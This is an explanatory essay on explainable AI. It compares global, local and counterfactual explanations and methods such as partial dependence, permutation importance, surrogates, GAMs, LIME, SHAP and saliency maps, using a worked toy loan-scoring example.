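# Global, local and counterfactual explanations of AI systems, and whether accuracy costs interpretability

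## What can be explained about an AI system, and at which level?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science concerned with making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. This was fairly easy with early systems. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that people had written, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past examples, and nobody writes down what the numbers mean. One prediction from a neural network, a common type of machine-learning model, can take millions of multiplications, as Molnar (2025) notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. Researchers call a model a black box when its workings are secret or too complex to follow directly.

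Black boxes can do harm that nobody intended or noticed. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program made no reference to ethnicity, but surnames and places of birth served as proxies for it, and the program lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities getting an interview. A rejected applicant asking about her own form would have needed a different explanation from an inspector asking about the program as a whole.

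### One loan, three explanations

A made-up lender makes the difference concrete. It gives every applicant a score:

Score = 2 × income − debt × (1 − guarantor)

Income is in thousands of euros a month. Debt is in thousands of euros and is never negative. Guarantor is 1 if someone else has promised to repay the loan should the borrower fail to, and 0 otherwise. The lender approves the loan if the score is 4 or more. Ana has an income of 3, a debt of 4 and no guarantor, so she scores 2 and the lender refuses her.

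A **global explanation** describes how a model behaves over all the inputs it may receive. This lender's model adds two points for each thousand euros of monthly income, subtracts one for each thousand euros of debt unless the applicant has a guarantor, and has a pass mark of 4.

A **local explanation** is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. For example, Ana fell below the pass mark despite her income because she had debt and no guarantor to cancel it.

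A **counterfactual explanation** is a statement of how an input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. With a guarantor, and everything else unchanged, Ana would have got the loan. (A smaller debt or a higher income could also have done it, so she has more than one such explanation.)

Real systems are rarely this simple. The advantage of the toy is that anybody can check an explanation of it against the formula.

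### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary is about ten years old and still unsettled. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word. He divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which covers whatever else people can get from a trained model, such as a verbal justification or a similar past case. Lipton already used "local explanation" for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. He warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

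A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished global explanations, such as the key features that govern galaxy formation, from local ones, such as why a loan application was rejected. They offered the distinction as a hypothesis, to be tested by experiment, about which tasks call for similar explanations. Guidotti and colleagues then turned it into formal problems: explaining a whole black box, explaining one of its outcomes, inspecting how its outputs respond to its inputs, or building a transparent model in the first place. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, traces the discussion of counterfactual explanations of automated decisions to a 2018 law journal article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Molnar's textbook now combines all of this in one classification, which sorts methods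 by whether the model is readable by design and, if not, by whether the method addresses single predictions or a whole dataset.

### Who asks which question

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) matched families of explanation methods to a list of questions users might ask, and showed the list to 20 designers of AI products at IBM. They matched global methods mainly to "how does the system work?" and local methods to "why this output?". They matched counterfactual methods to "why not the other output?", "what if this had changed?" and "how do I get that result instead?".

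Different people tend to ask these questions. In Molnar's view, a developer who wants to improve a model mostly needs global explanations and uses local ones for odd cases. The record with the largest prediction error, for example, might reveal a flaw in the model, or someone may have mislabelled it. Auditors and regulators also need global explanations, because bias is a pattern across many decisions. A rejected applicant to St George's could not have found the pattern in her own letter. The person affected by a decision usually wants to know why it went against her and what would have reversed it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) cites work by Byrne arguing that people in this position often prefer explanations that show them how to reach a better outcome.

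Räz thinks this division of labour can disadvantage the person affected. A counterfactual shows how the applicant would have needed to be different under the existing model, but it may be better to ask whether the lender should use another model. Ana might want to know why the formula lets a guarantor offset a debt of any size, and she has as much reason to ask that as an auditor does.

### Is a counterfactual really a third level?

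Authors disagree on whether counterfactuals are a separate category of explanation or a kind of local explanation. Liao and colleagues list them separately from global and local explanations, in a category adapted from the inspection problem in the survey by Guidotti and colleagues. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, classes counterfactuals as a common kind of local explanation, as does Molnar.

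NIST and Molnar have the stronger case on scope alone, since Ana's counterfactual is only about Ana. But an example from Amgoud and Cooper shows why a separate heading for counterfactuals is useful. Alice is told she is not eligible for a loan because her annual income is $20,000. That reason explains the decision but doesn't tell her what income she would need. The counterfactual adds that she would have been eligible at $35,000.

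Amgoud and Cooper also show that counterfactuals can be global. They imagine a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) that picks an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on every hot day and on no other. "Had it not been hot, the choice would not have been the beach" is therefore true of all beach days, so it explains the whole class. No such statement holds for the other two outings, mountain and cinema, because no single temperature or activity is common to all mountain days or to all cinema days. Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of counterfactual from a set of formal requirements, two global and three local. Nearly all existing methods produce just one of the local types.

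"Counterfactual" describes a kind of question that people can ask about one case or a whole class of cases, but in practice it nearly always means one case. The distinction matters little for a very small model. Räz points out that complete information about a model's inputs and outputs entails the answer to every counterfactual question, and anyone who has the lender's formula can work out all of Ana's options. When a function is too complex for a person to grasp, people have to rely on approximations or a few particular scenarios.

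### Groups of cases and parts of models

Some explanations cover more than one decision but less than the whole model. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, describes two ways to explain a group of cases: run a global method on the group as though it were the entire dataset, or explain each case separately and then list or combine the results. Among the lender's applicants, those with a guarantor form a natural group. For them, the decision depends only on income and not on debt. That explanation is exact for the group but does not hold for the lender's customers in general.

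Counterfactual explanations can also apply to groups of cases. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, sorts counterfactual methods into local, group-wise and global. Global methods look for changes that apply to an entire class of cases. In the benchmark, they often lost validity, meaning their proposed changes failed to flip the decision. Group-wise methods, which work on subgroups, largely avoided this problem.

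People can also explain one part of a model, such as a single weight in a linear model (a model that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results). Parts are easy to misread because their meaning can depend on the model's other inputs. Molnar's earlier chapter describes a model of house prices in which an extra room lowers the predicted price. The model already counts floor area, so an extra room in the same area means smaller rooms, which buyers in that market like less. Lipton notes that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Similarly, nobody can tell from the lender's debt term what a thousand euros of debt does to a score without knowing about the guarantor.

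In his chapter, Molnar doubts that anyone can picture even a linear model with five inputs at once. If he is right, much of what is called global understanding is an understanding of separate parts, each resting on the unstated assumption that everything else stays the same.

Explanations can also cover more than a single model. Lipton counts understanding the training algorithm as a form of transparency, and Räz discusses explanations of entire families of models, such as why large neural networks do well on data they were not trained on. These explanations concern machine learning in general, so Ana and her lender would learn little from them about this loan.

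### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

The level of an explanation is separate from how it is produced. An **interpretable model** is one whose structure people can read, such as the lender's formula or a short decision tree, which is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. The model itself is a global explanation, and Phillips and colleagues observe that tracing a single input through it also gives a local one.

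A **post hoc explanation** comes from a separate method that somebody applies after training. Suppose the lender kept its formula secret and replied only "yes" or "no". An outsider could send in thousands of invented applications and fit a simple model to the replies. This imitation is a surrogate model. A global surrogate imitates the black box everywhere. A local surrogate imitates it only in the neighbourhood of one case, where, as Pratesi and Guidotti explain in *Global vs Local Explanations*, a simple model has an easier job. Both routes, then, lead to both levels. (The common claim that accuracy costs interpretability is about which models people can read, and not about levels.)

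The two routes are not clearly separate. Logistic regression, an established method in medical research, is known as a readable model, but Molnar notes that users must process its coefficients further before they can interpret them as odds ratios. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

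**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds, and insist that researchers measure the two separately. If a clerk told Ana that she had not been a customer for long enough, she might well believe it, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the formula doesn't use that information.

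Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that never took place, which they suggest may be the worst case of all. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

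A surrogate can also match a black box's outputs without being faithful to its reasoning. Guidotti and colleagues use the term fidelity for how often the outputs match. Jacovi and Goldberg spell out the further assumption needed to infer faithfulness from high fidelity, which is that two models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning. An imitation of the St George's program that took ethnicity directly as an input might have agreed with the original on nearly every applicant and still have misdescribed how it worked. An explanation can also be faithful when the decision is bad. Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so a lender can turn away a safe borrower and explain the refusal correctly.

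Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even interpretable models, which people read directly, need proof that their explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's reasoning. They cite the example of attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that assigns weights to the words of an input. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful. Because an explanation that simplifies a model has to leave something out, nearly every method would fail a strict yes-or-no test. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, which may vary between tasks and even between regions of inputs.

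## What can an explanation of the whole model establish?

Ana's lender can read its whole formula at a glance, but anyone who wants a global explanation of a bank's model made of hundreds of decision trees has to summarise it. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects each produce a curve showing how the output changes with one feature. Permutation importance gives each feature a single number, and a global surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. All of these methods need only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, not access to its internals.

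### An average that describes nobody

The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence in 2001. To see how a model responds to debt, an analyst takes a set of real applicants, sets everybody's debt to the same value, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's outputs. She repeats this for other values of debt and plots the averages. For N applicants and a model f:

PD(d) = (1/N) × Σ f(applicant i, with debt set to d)

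Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have a guarantor, independently of income and debt, and that the average income is 3. Each extra thousand euros of debt costs half of the applicants one point and the other half nothing, so:

PD(d) = 2 × 3 − 0.5 × d = 6 − 0.5d

The plot is a straight line that falls by half a point per thousand euros of debt, but no applicant's score falls at that rate. Each extra thousand euros lowers Ana's score by 1 point and doesn't change the score of anyone with a guarantor. The line reaches the pass mark of 4 at a debt of 4,000 euros, so a reader could easily conclude that someone with an average income and that debt gets the loan. Ana has exactly that income and debt, and the lender refused her.

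In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing one curve per case instead of their average. They called this an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. Ana's curve is 6 − d. An applicant with the same income and a guarantor has a flat line at 6. The partial dependence curve is the mean of all the ICE curves, so an ICE plot shows whether that mean resembles any individual curve.

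Goldstein and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated cases. One feature raised the outcome by 5 per unit in about half of the cases and lowered it by 5 per unit in the rest, depending on the sign of another feature. They trained a model of many small decision trees on the data. The partial dependence curve for the first feature was nearly flat, as if the feature didn't matter, while the ICE curves clearly rose or fell. In a model of real Boston house prices, the age of the homes in an area also barely affected the predicted price on average. Colouring the ICE curves by number of rooms showed that predictions tended to rise with age in areas of larger homes and fall in areas of smaller ones.

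The analyst still has to find the feature that separates the curves, and in this example the feature chosen for the colouring was a good guess. ICE plots also become hard to read with many cases because the lines cover each other, as *VINE* (2019) notes.

### How much a model relies on a feature

Permutation importance comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, which are models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst measures the model's error on cases with known outcomes. Then she shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant receives some other applicant's value, and measures the error again:

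Importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the model's error after shuffling a feature by its original error, instead of subtracting one from the other. A ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature.

Unlike partial dependence, this method needs the true outcomes, so Ana's lender would have to know which past borrowers repaid. The result also has no direction, so even if guarantors had high importance, the lender would not know whether having one helps or hurts an applicant.

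The number measures how much one model relies on the guarantor column, not whether that column is needed to predict repayment. If the lender dropped the column and trained a new model, that model might predict just as well by using other columns that carry the same information. More generally, Fisher and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can rely on quite different features.

### Pregnant men

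Partial dependence and permutation importance both combine values from different people, which can produce impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column labels some men as pregnant, and the importance score then depends partly on the model's predictions for them.

The lender's formula gives the answer its authors intended even for an absurd applicant. A trained model has no data on such applicants, so its output for them is an accident of the training method. Hooker and Mentch measured how this distorts permutation importance, using simulated data in which they knew the true weight of each of ten features. They correlated two of the features at 0.9 and left the rest independent. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated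 pair above three other features with the same true weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. For linear regression, the ranking stayed correct. The error requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a very common combination.

Their recommendations include removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature in a way that preserves its relation to the other features. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that this kind of shuffling understates the importance of correlated features. If income and rent move together, a shuffle that preserves their relation hardly changes either, so both look unimportant even when the model uses both heavily. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reflects the opposite view, criticizing ordinary permutation importance for letting a feature keep its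 score when another feature nearly duplicates it.

I would be misleading to treat this as a purely technical dispute, since the two camps want different things from the word "important".

An auditor who asks whether a model uses rent data at all is asking about the current model, while a lender deciding whether to stop collecting that data wants to know what would be lost without it.

### Accumulated local effects

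Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, designed accumulated local effects (ALE) to replace partial dependence where features are correlated. The analyst cuts the range of debt into narrow intervals. For each applicant whose real debt lies in an interval, she asks the model for two outputs, one with the debt at the upper edge and one at the lower edge, and takes the difference. She averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

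ALE(d) = Σ (average difference in each interval up to d) − constant

The constant only centres the curve on zero. Each applicant's debt moves no further than the edge of its own interval, so the model gets almost no impossible applicants. Taking differences also cancels whatever the other features contribute on their own.

Apley compared ALE and partial dependence on 200 simulated cases with two nearly identical features, one with a straight-line effect and the other with a quadratic effect. For a decision tree trained on these cases, the ALE curves came close to the true effects, but the partial dependence curves did not. Partial dependence also needs 25 times as many model outputs as ALE for a curve with 50 points.

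ALE still averages over applicants for whom debt has different effects. Suppose each thousand of debt lowers the score by 1 point for applicants without a guarantor and has no effect for those with one. If half the applicants at every level of debt have a guarantor, the ALE curve falls by 0.5 points per thousand, just as the partial dependence curve does, even though no applicant's score changes at that rate. If instead everyone with a debt above 10,000 has a guarantor and nobody else does, the ALE curve falls by 1 point per thousand up to 10,000 and is flat after that. This is right for small changes at every level of debt. But read from end to end, the curve implies that going from no debt to 15,000 lowers the score by 10 points, when the score would fall by 15 points for an applicant without a guarantor and not at all for an applicant with one. Apley warns against interpreting single-feature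 curves in isolation when features interact strongly, and also defines ALE plots for pairs of features.

### Imitating the whole model

A global surrogate goes further, because it is a substitute for the whole model. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an early algorithm for building one, which queries a neural network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Analysts score a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the original model's on inputs held out of training.

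For yes-or-no decisions she can count how often they match. For numerical outputs, a common score for fidelity is:

R² = 1 − (average squared gap between the two models' outputs) / (variance of the black box's outputs)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the black box's average output.

A high score can go with a wrong account of the model. Let the lender's applicants have an average debt of 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and incomes with a standard deviation of 1, all independent of each other and of the guarantors. The best linear surrogate for the score is:

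Score ≈ 2 × income − 0.5 × debt + 4 × guarantor − 2

The explanation has a fidelity of 0.90 and gives Ana her exact score of 2, but what it implies about debt is false for every applicant. It also adds 4 points for a guarantor when the applicant has no debt, whereas the real formula adds none.

Real surrogates have similar scores. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, the best surrogates scored between 0.81 and 0.95, leaving roughly 5% to 19% of the variance in the model's marks unexplained. Those surrogates were random forests, which are hardly readable themselves.

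A surrogate that matches most of a model's behaviour may still miss what makes the model better than a simple one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it with a fidelity of 0.92. Against the real costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression and only 0.67 for the surrogate.

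The largest of these comparisons, *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), used 67 benchmark datasets and 11 simulations to test 12 methods for turning a random forest into something readable. It scored each result separately for matching the forest's predictions and for using the same features as the forest. No method was best at everything. In two of the simulations, the method that best reproduced the forest's use of features was the worst at reproducing its predictions. Where the true effects were linear, a linear surrogate matched the predictions well but not the use of features. These results are direct evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that two models can agree in their outputs but differ in their reasoning.

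Perfect fidelity is sometimes possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest can be converted into a single decision tree with identical outputs. But that tree may be too large for anyone to read.

### A model that is its own explanation

A **generalised additive model** (GAM) avoids the problem of fidelity, because people can read the model itself. It has one curve per feature and adds up their values:

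g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve fitted to the data during training, and g is a fixed conversion. For a yes-or-no outcome, g usually turns a probability into log odds, so that the sum of the curves can take any value. In a GAM, all the ICE curves for a feature are parallel, and both partial dependence and ALE recover the feature's curve, apart from a constant.

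In the lender's formula, the effect of debt depends on the guarantor, so the formula is not a GAM. It fits an extended form that also has terms for selected pairs of features, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) calls a GA²M. People can view each pair as a heat map. The lender's version would have a straight line for income and one heat map for debt and guarantor.

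### The pneumonia study

Caruana and colleagues used this kind of model to revisit a problem from the mid-1990s. A large research project had set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they achieved an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

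The project also trained a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to a talk abstract on the project, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked doctors about the rule, and they said that asthma was a serious risk factor but that the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent home patients who needed that care to survive.

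The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. So the team chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

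Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the original datasets, which had 46 features and 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than a random forest. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time anyone could see this in the graphs. Experts could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Because every term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not shift the model's overall level of risk.

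The graphs showed other oddities. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because the dataset recorded a rate of zero for the 91% of patients whose pulse was normal or unmeasured. Risk appeared to drop above the age of 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to the very small number of patients that old.

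Researchers found the asthma rule in the 1990s through a readable model, not through an explanation of the neural network. A partial dependence plot of the network might have shown the same pattern. Permutation importance could not have, because it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. With either the readable model or the plot, someone had to know that asthma is dangerous to recognize the problem. If treatment had made a dangerous condition look only somewhat less dangerous, the pattern could have passed as normal.

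The rule makes the model wrong for deciding who gets care, but Caruana (2022), in slides for a later talk, calls the unrepaired model correct for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get.

### Reliance, causes and rare cases

Global methods are most useful for estimating how much a model relies on particular features, even when the model is secret. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They considered the whole range of models that could predict COMPAS scores fairly well, and measured the most and the least that any of them relied on race and sex. They concluded that these features and their proxies were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did.

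However, measuring a model's reliance on its features can miss discrimination by a trait that isn't one of them. Zhu and Apley require that any feature absent from a model get an importance of zero. By that standard, ethnicity had no importance in the St George's program, although the program discriminated by ethnicity through surnames and places of birth.

A model's reliance on a feature also does not establish that the feature causes the outcome. Zhu and Apley give the example of a model that predicts scurvy among sailors from their citrus consumption. The model would give citrus great importance, but boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling degrades the vitamin C that prevents scurvy. An explanation can describe such a model perfectly and still mislead anyone who treats it as medical advice.

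A summary of the model is not enough to explain a single decision, as Ana's place on the partial dependence curve showed. A GAM is an exception because its terms give the exact contributions to any one patient's score. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms, and they listed the largest ones for individual patients.

Rare behaviour is the hardest for a global summary to catch. If the lender added a clause refusing everyone from one village, home to one applicant in a thousand, a surrogate that was perfect except for lacking the clause would still match 99.9% of decisions. Shuffling the village column would barely change the model's error. Averages can also hide a surrogate's poor fidelity in larger groups. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas of California, where a linear surrogate had a fidelity of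 about 0.65. In the poorest tenth of areas, which the training data had left out, fidelity fell to 0.29.

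## What can an explanation of a single decision establish?

The partial dependence curve for debt was accurate for the lender's applicants on average, but not for Ana. To explain a single refusal like hers, most analysts use a **feature attribution**, a local explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are the best-known methods for calculating one. Their results often look alike when shown as a short bar chart or a coloured image, but each method's numbers mean something different.

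### A straight line around one applicant

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it needs only the model's outputs. To explain Ana's score, an analyst would:

1. invent a few thousand applicants by randomly changing Ana's features;
2. run each of them through the lender's model;
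3. give each a weight that shrinks with distance from Ana;
4. fit a linear model with few features to the scores, so that errors on the applicants most like Ana count most.

The linear model g minimises this sum:

Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where weight(z) = exp(−distance(z, Ana)² / σ²)

Here f is the lender's model, z is each invented applicant in turn, and σ is a width the analyst chooses. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For text, LIME deletes random words instead of changing numbers, and for images it greys out random patches.

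The result depends on the width σ. If σ is small, nearly all the weight goes to applicants who, like Ana, have no guarantor, and g falls by 1 point per thousand euros of debt, which is correct for her. If σ is so large that applicants with a guarantor carry half the weight, g falls by only 0.5 points, the same misleading rate as the partial dependence curve. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) reproduces a drawing of the same problem, in which straight lines fitted around one point of a curve differ greatly depending on how much of the curve they cover.

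Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no straight line will be faithful to the model if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. But the analyst can at least measure how well g fits the invented cases and report that fit along with the coefficients.

### Dividing up the gap between two scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It treats the features as the team and divides among them the difference between the model's output and its output for a **baseline**, the reference input or population against which the analyst measures each feature's contribution.

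Take as the baseline an applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 2 and a guarantor. The lender's formula gives that applicant 8 points and Ana 2, so there are 6 points to account for. The analyst turns the baseline applicant into Ana one feature at a time and notes how the score changes at each step. The order matters, because the extra debt costs nothing while the guarantor is still there. Shapley's rule is to try every order and take the average:

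| Order of changes | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, guarantor | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Income, guarantor, debt | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Debt, income, guarantor | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Debt, guarantor, income | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Guarantor, income, debt | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Guarantor, debt, income | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Average** | **−2** | **−1** | **−3** |

The general formula for feature i among M features is:

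φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have Ana's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

People usually defend this average as the only division that meets four conditions of fairness. The attributions must add up to the gap. Features that play identical roles must get equal shares, and a feature that never affects the output must get nothing. If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions must be the sums of theirs. Lundberg and Lee proved uniqueness from a slightly different list, which includes consistency. This condition requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least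 as much as before in every combination.

Thirty features can be combined in over a billion ways, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but replaces LIME's distance weights with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

### The same refusal against other baselines

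Now suppose the baseline applicant has no guarantor either. That applicant scores 6, and Ana's attributions become −2 for income, −2 for debt and 0 for the guarantor, because a feature that is the same for both applicants cannot explain a difference between their scores. Both sets of attributions are correct, even though the largest factor in the first is zero in the second and neither Ana nor the model has changed.

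In practice SHAP's baseline is usually a whole population, and the calculation averages over its members. The lender's applicants from the earlier examples have an average score of 4, and half of them have a guarantor. Ana's income and debt are exactly average, so the missing guarantor now gets all the blame:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 4, debt 2, guarantor | 8 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
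| Income 4, debt 2, no guarantor | 6 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| All applicants | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The fairness conditions don't help to choose between these rows, because every row satisfies them all. Watson proposes choosing the baseline to suit the person asking. Two of his imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical records and the same predicted risk of diabetes. Bert wants to lower his risk without eating fewer carbohydrates, and Ernie wants to lower his without eating less fat. Watson compares each with a different group of relevant cases, so they get different Shapley values.

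When features are correlated, one must also choose between two versions of SHAP. The interventional version fills in missing features with values from random members of the population, which can create impossible cases such as Hooker and Mentch's pregnant men. The conditional version uses only values that plausibly go with the known features, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. If ethnicity were listed as a feature of the St George's program, its interventional value would be zero, but its conditional value could be large because the program used proxies for it. An auditor looking for discrimination might well prefer the conditional version, while a programmer looking for a bug might prefer the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

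### Gradients and saliency maps

For a neural network, the simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly and is calculated without a baseline. Colouring each pixel of an image by its gradient produces a saliency map. If the lender's guarantor feature could take values between 0 and 1, the gradient of Ana's score would be 2 for income, −1 for debt and 4 for the guarantor.

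Gradients miss features whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1. For an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though an input of 0 would have produced a different output. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x and multiplies by the distance covered:

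IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b)] dα

Along the path from the baseline with a guarantor (α = 0) to Ana (α = 1), debt is 2 + 2α and the guarantor value is 1 − α. The gradient for debt is −α, which averages −0.5, and debt rises by 2, so debt gets −1. The gradient for the guarantor is 2 + 2α, which averages 3, and the guarantor value falls by 1, so the guarantor gets −3. Income again gets −2.

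These match the Shapley values, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, both baseline values are 0, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

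The choice of baseline matters as much for integrated gradients as for SHAP. For images, the baseline is often all black, so a pixel that is black in the photograph gets an attribution of zero however much the model relies on it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples to the original argument that integrated gradients are the uniquely correct choice, and proves four replacement results, each from a different set of conditions.

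### Maps that ignore the model

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting from the output end. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change. In a separate test, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

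Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

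With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost its resemblance to the original almost at once. When the baseline is black, the method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image shows through whatever the gradients are. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a map from a randomised network for a real explanation.

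*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's outcome depends on the images used. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Researchers still use the original test, though with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges important shortcomings in it and treats it as one diagnostic among several.

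The check can still expose a problem, as in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection. On 40 apple images, randomising only the network's final classifier reduced the correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, the correlation was still 0.81 after the next block of the network was randomised too. SmoothGrad was better at locating the diseased spots, but *FedXCrop* warns that much of its map comes from the image rather than from anything the classifier learned.

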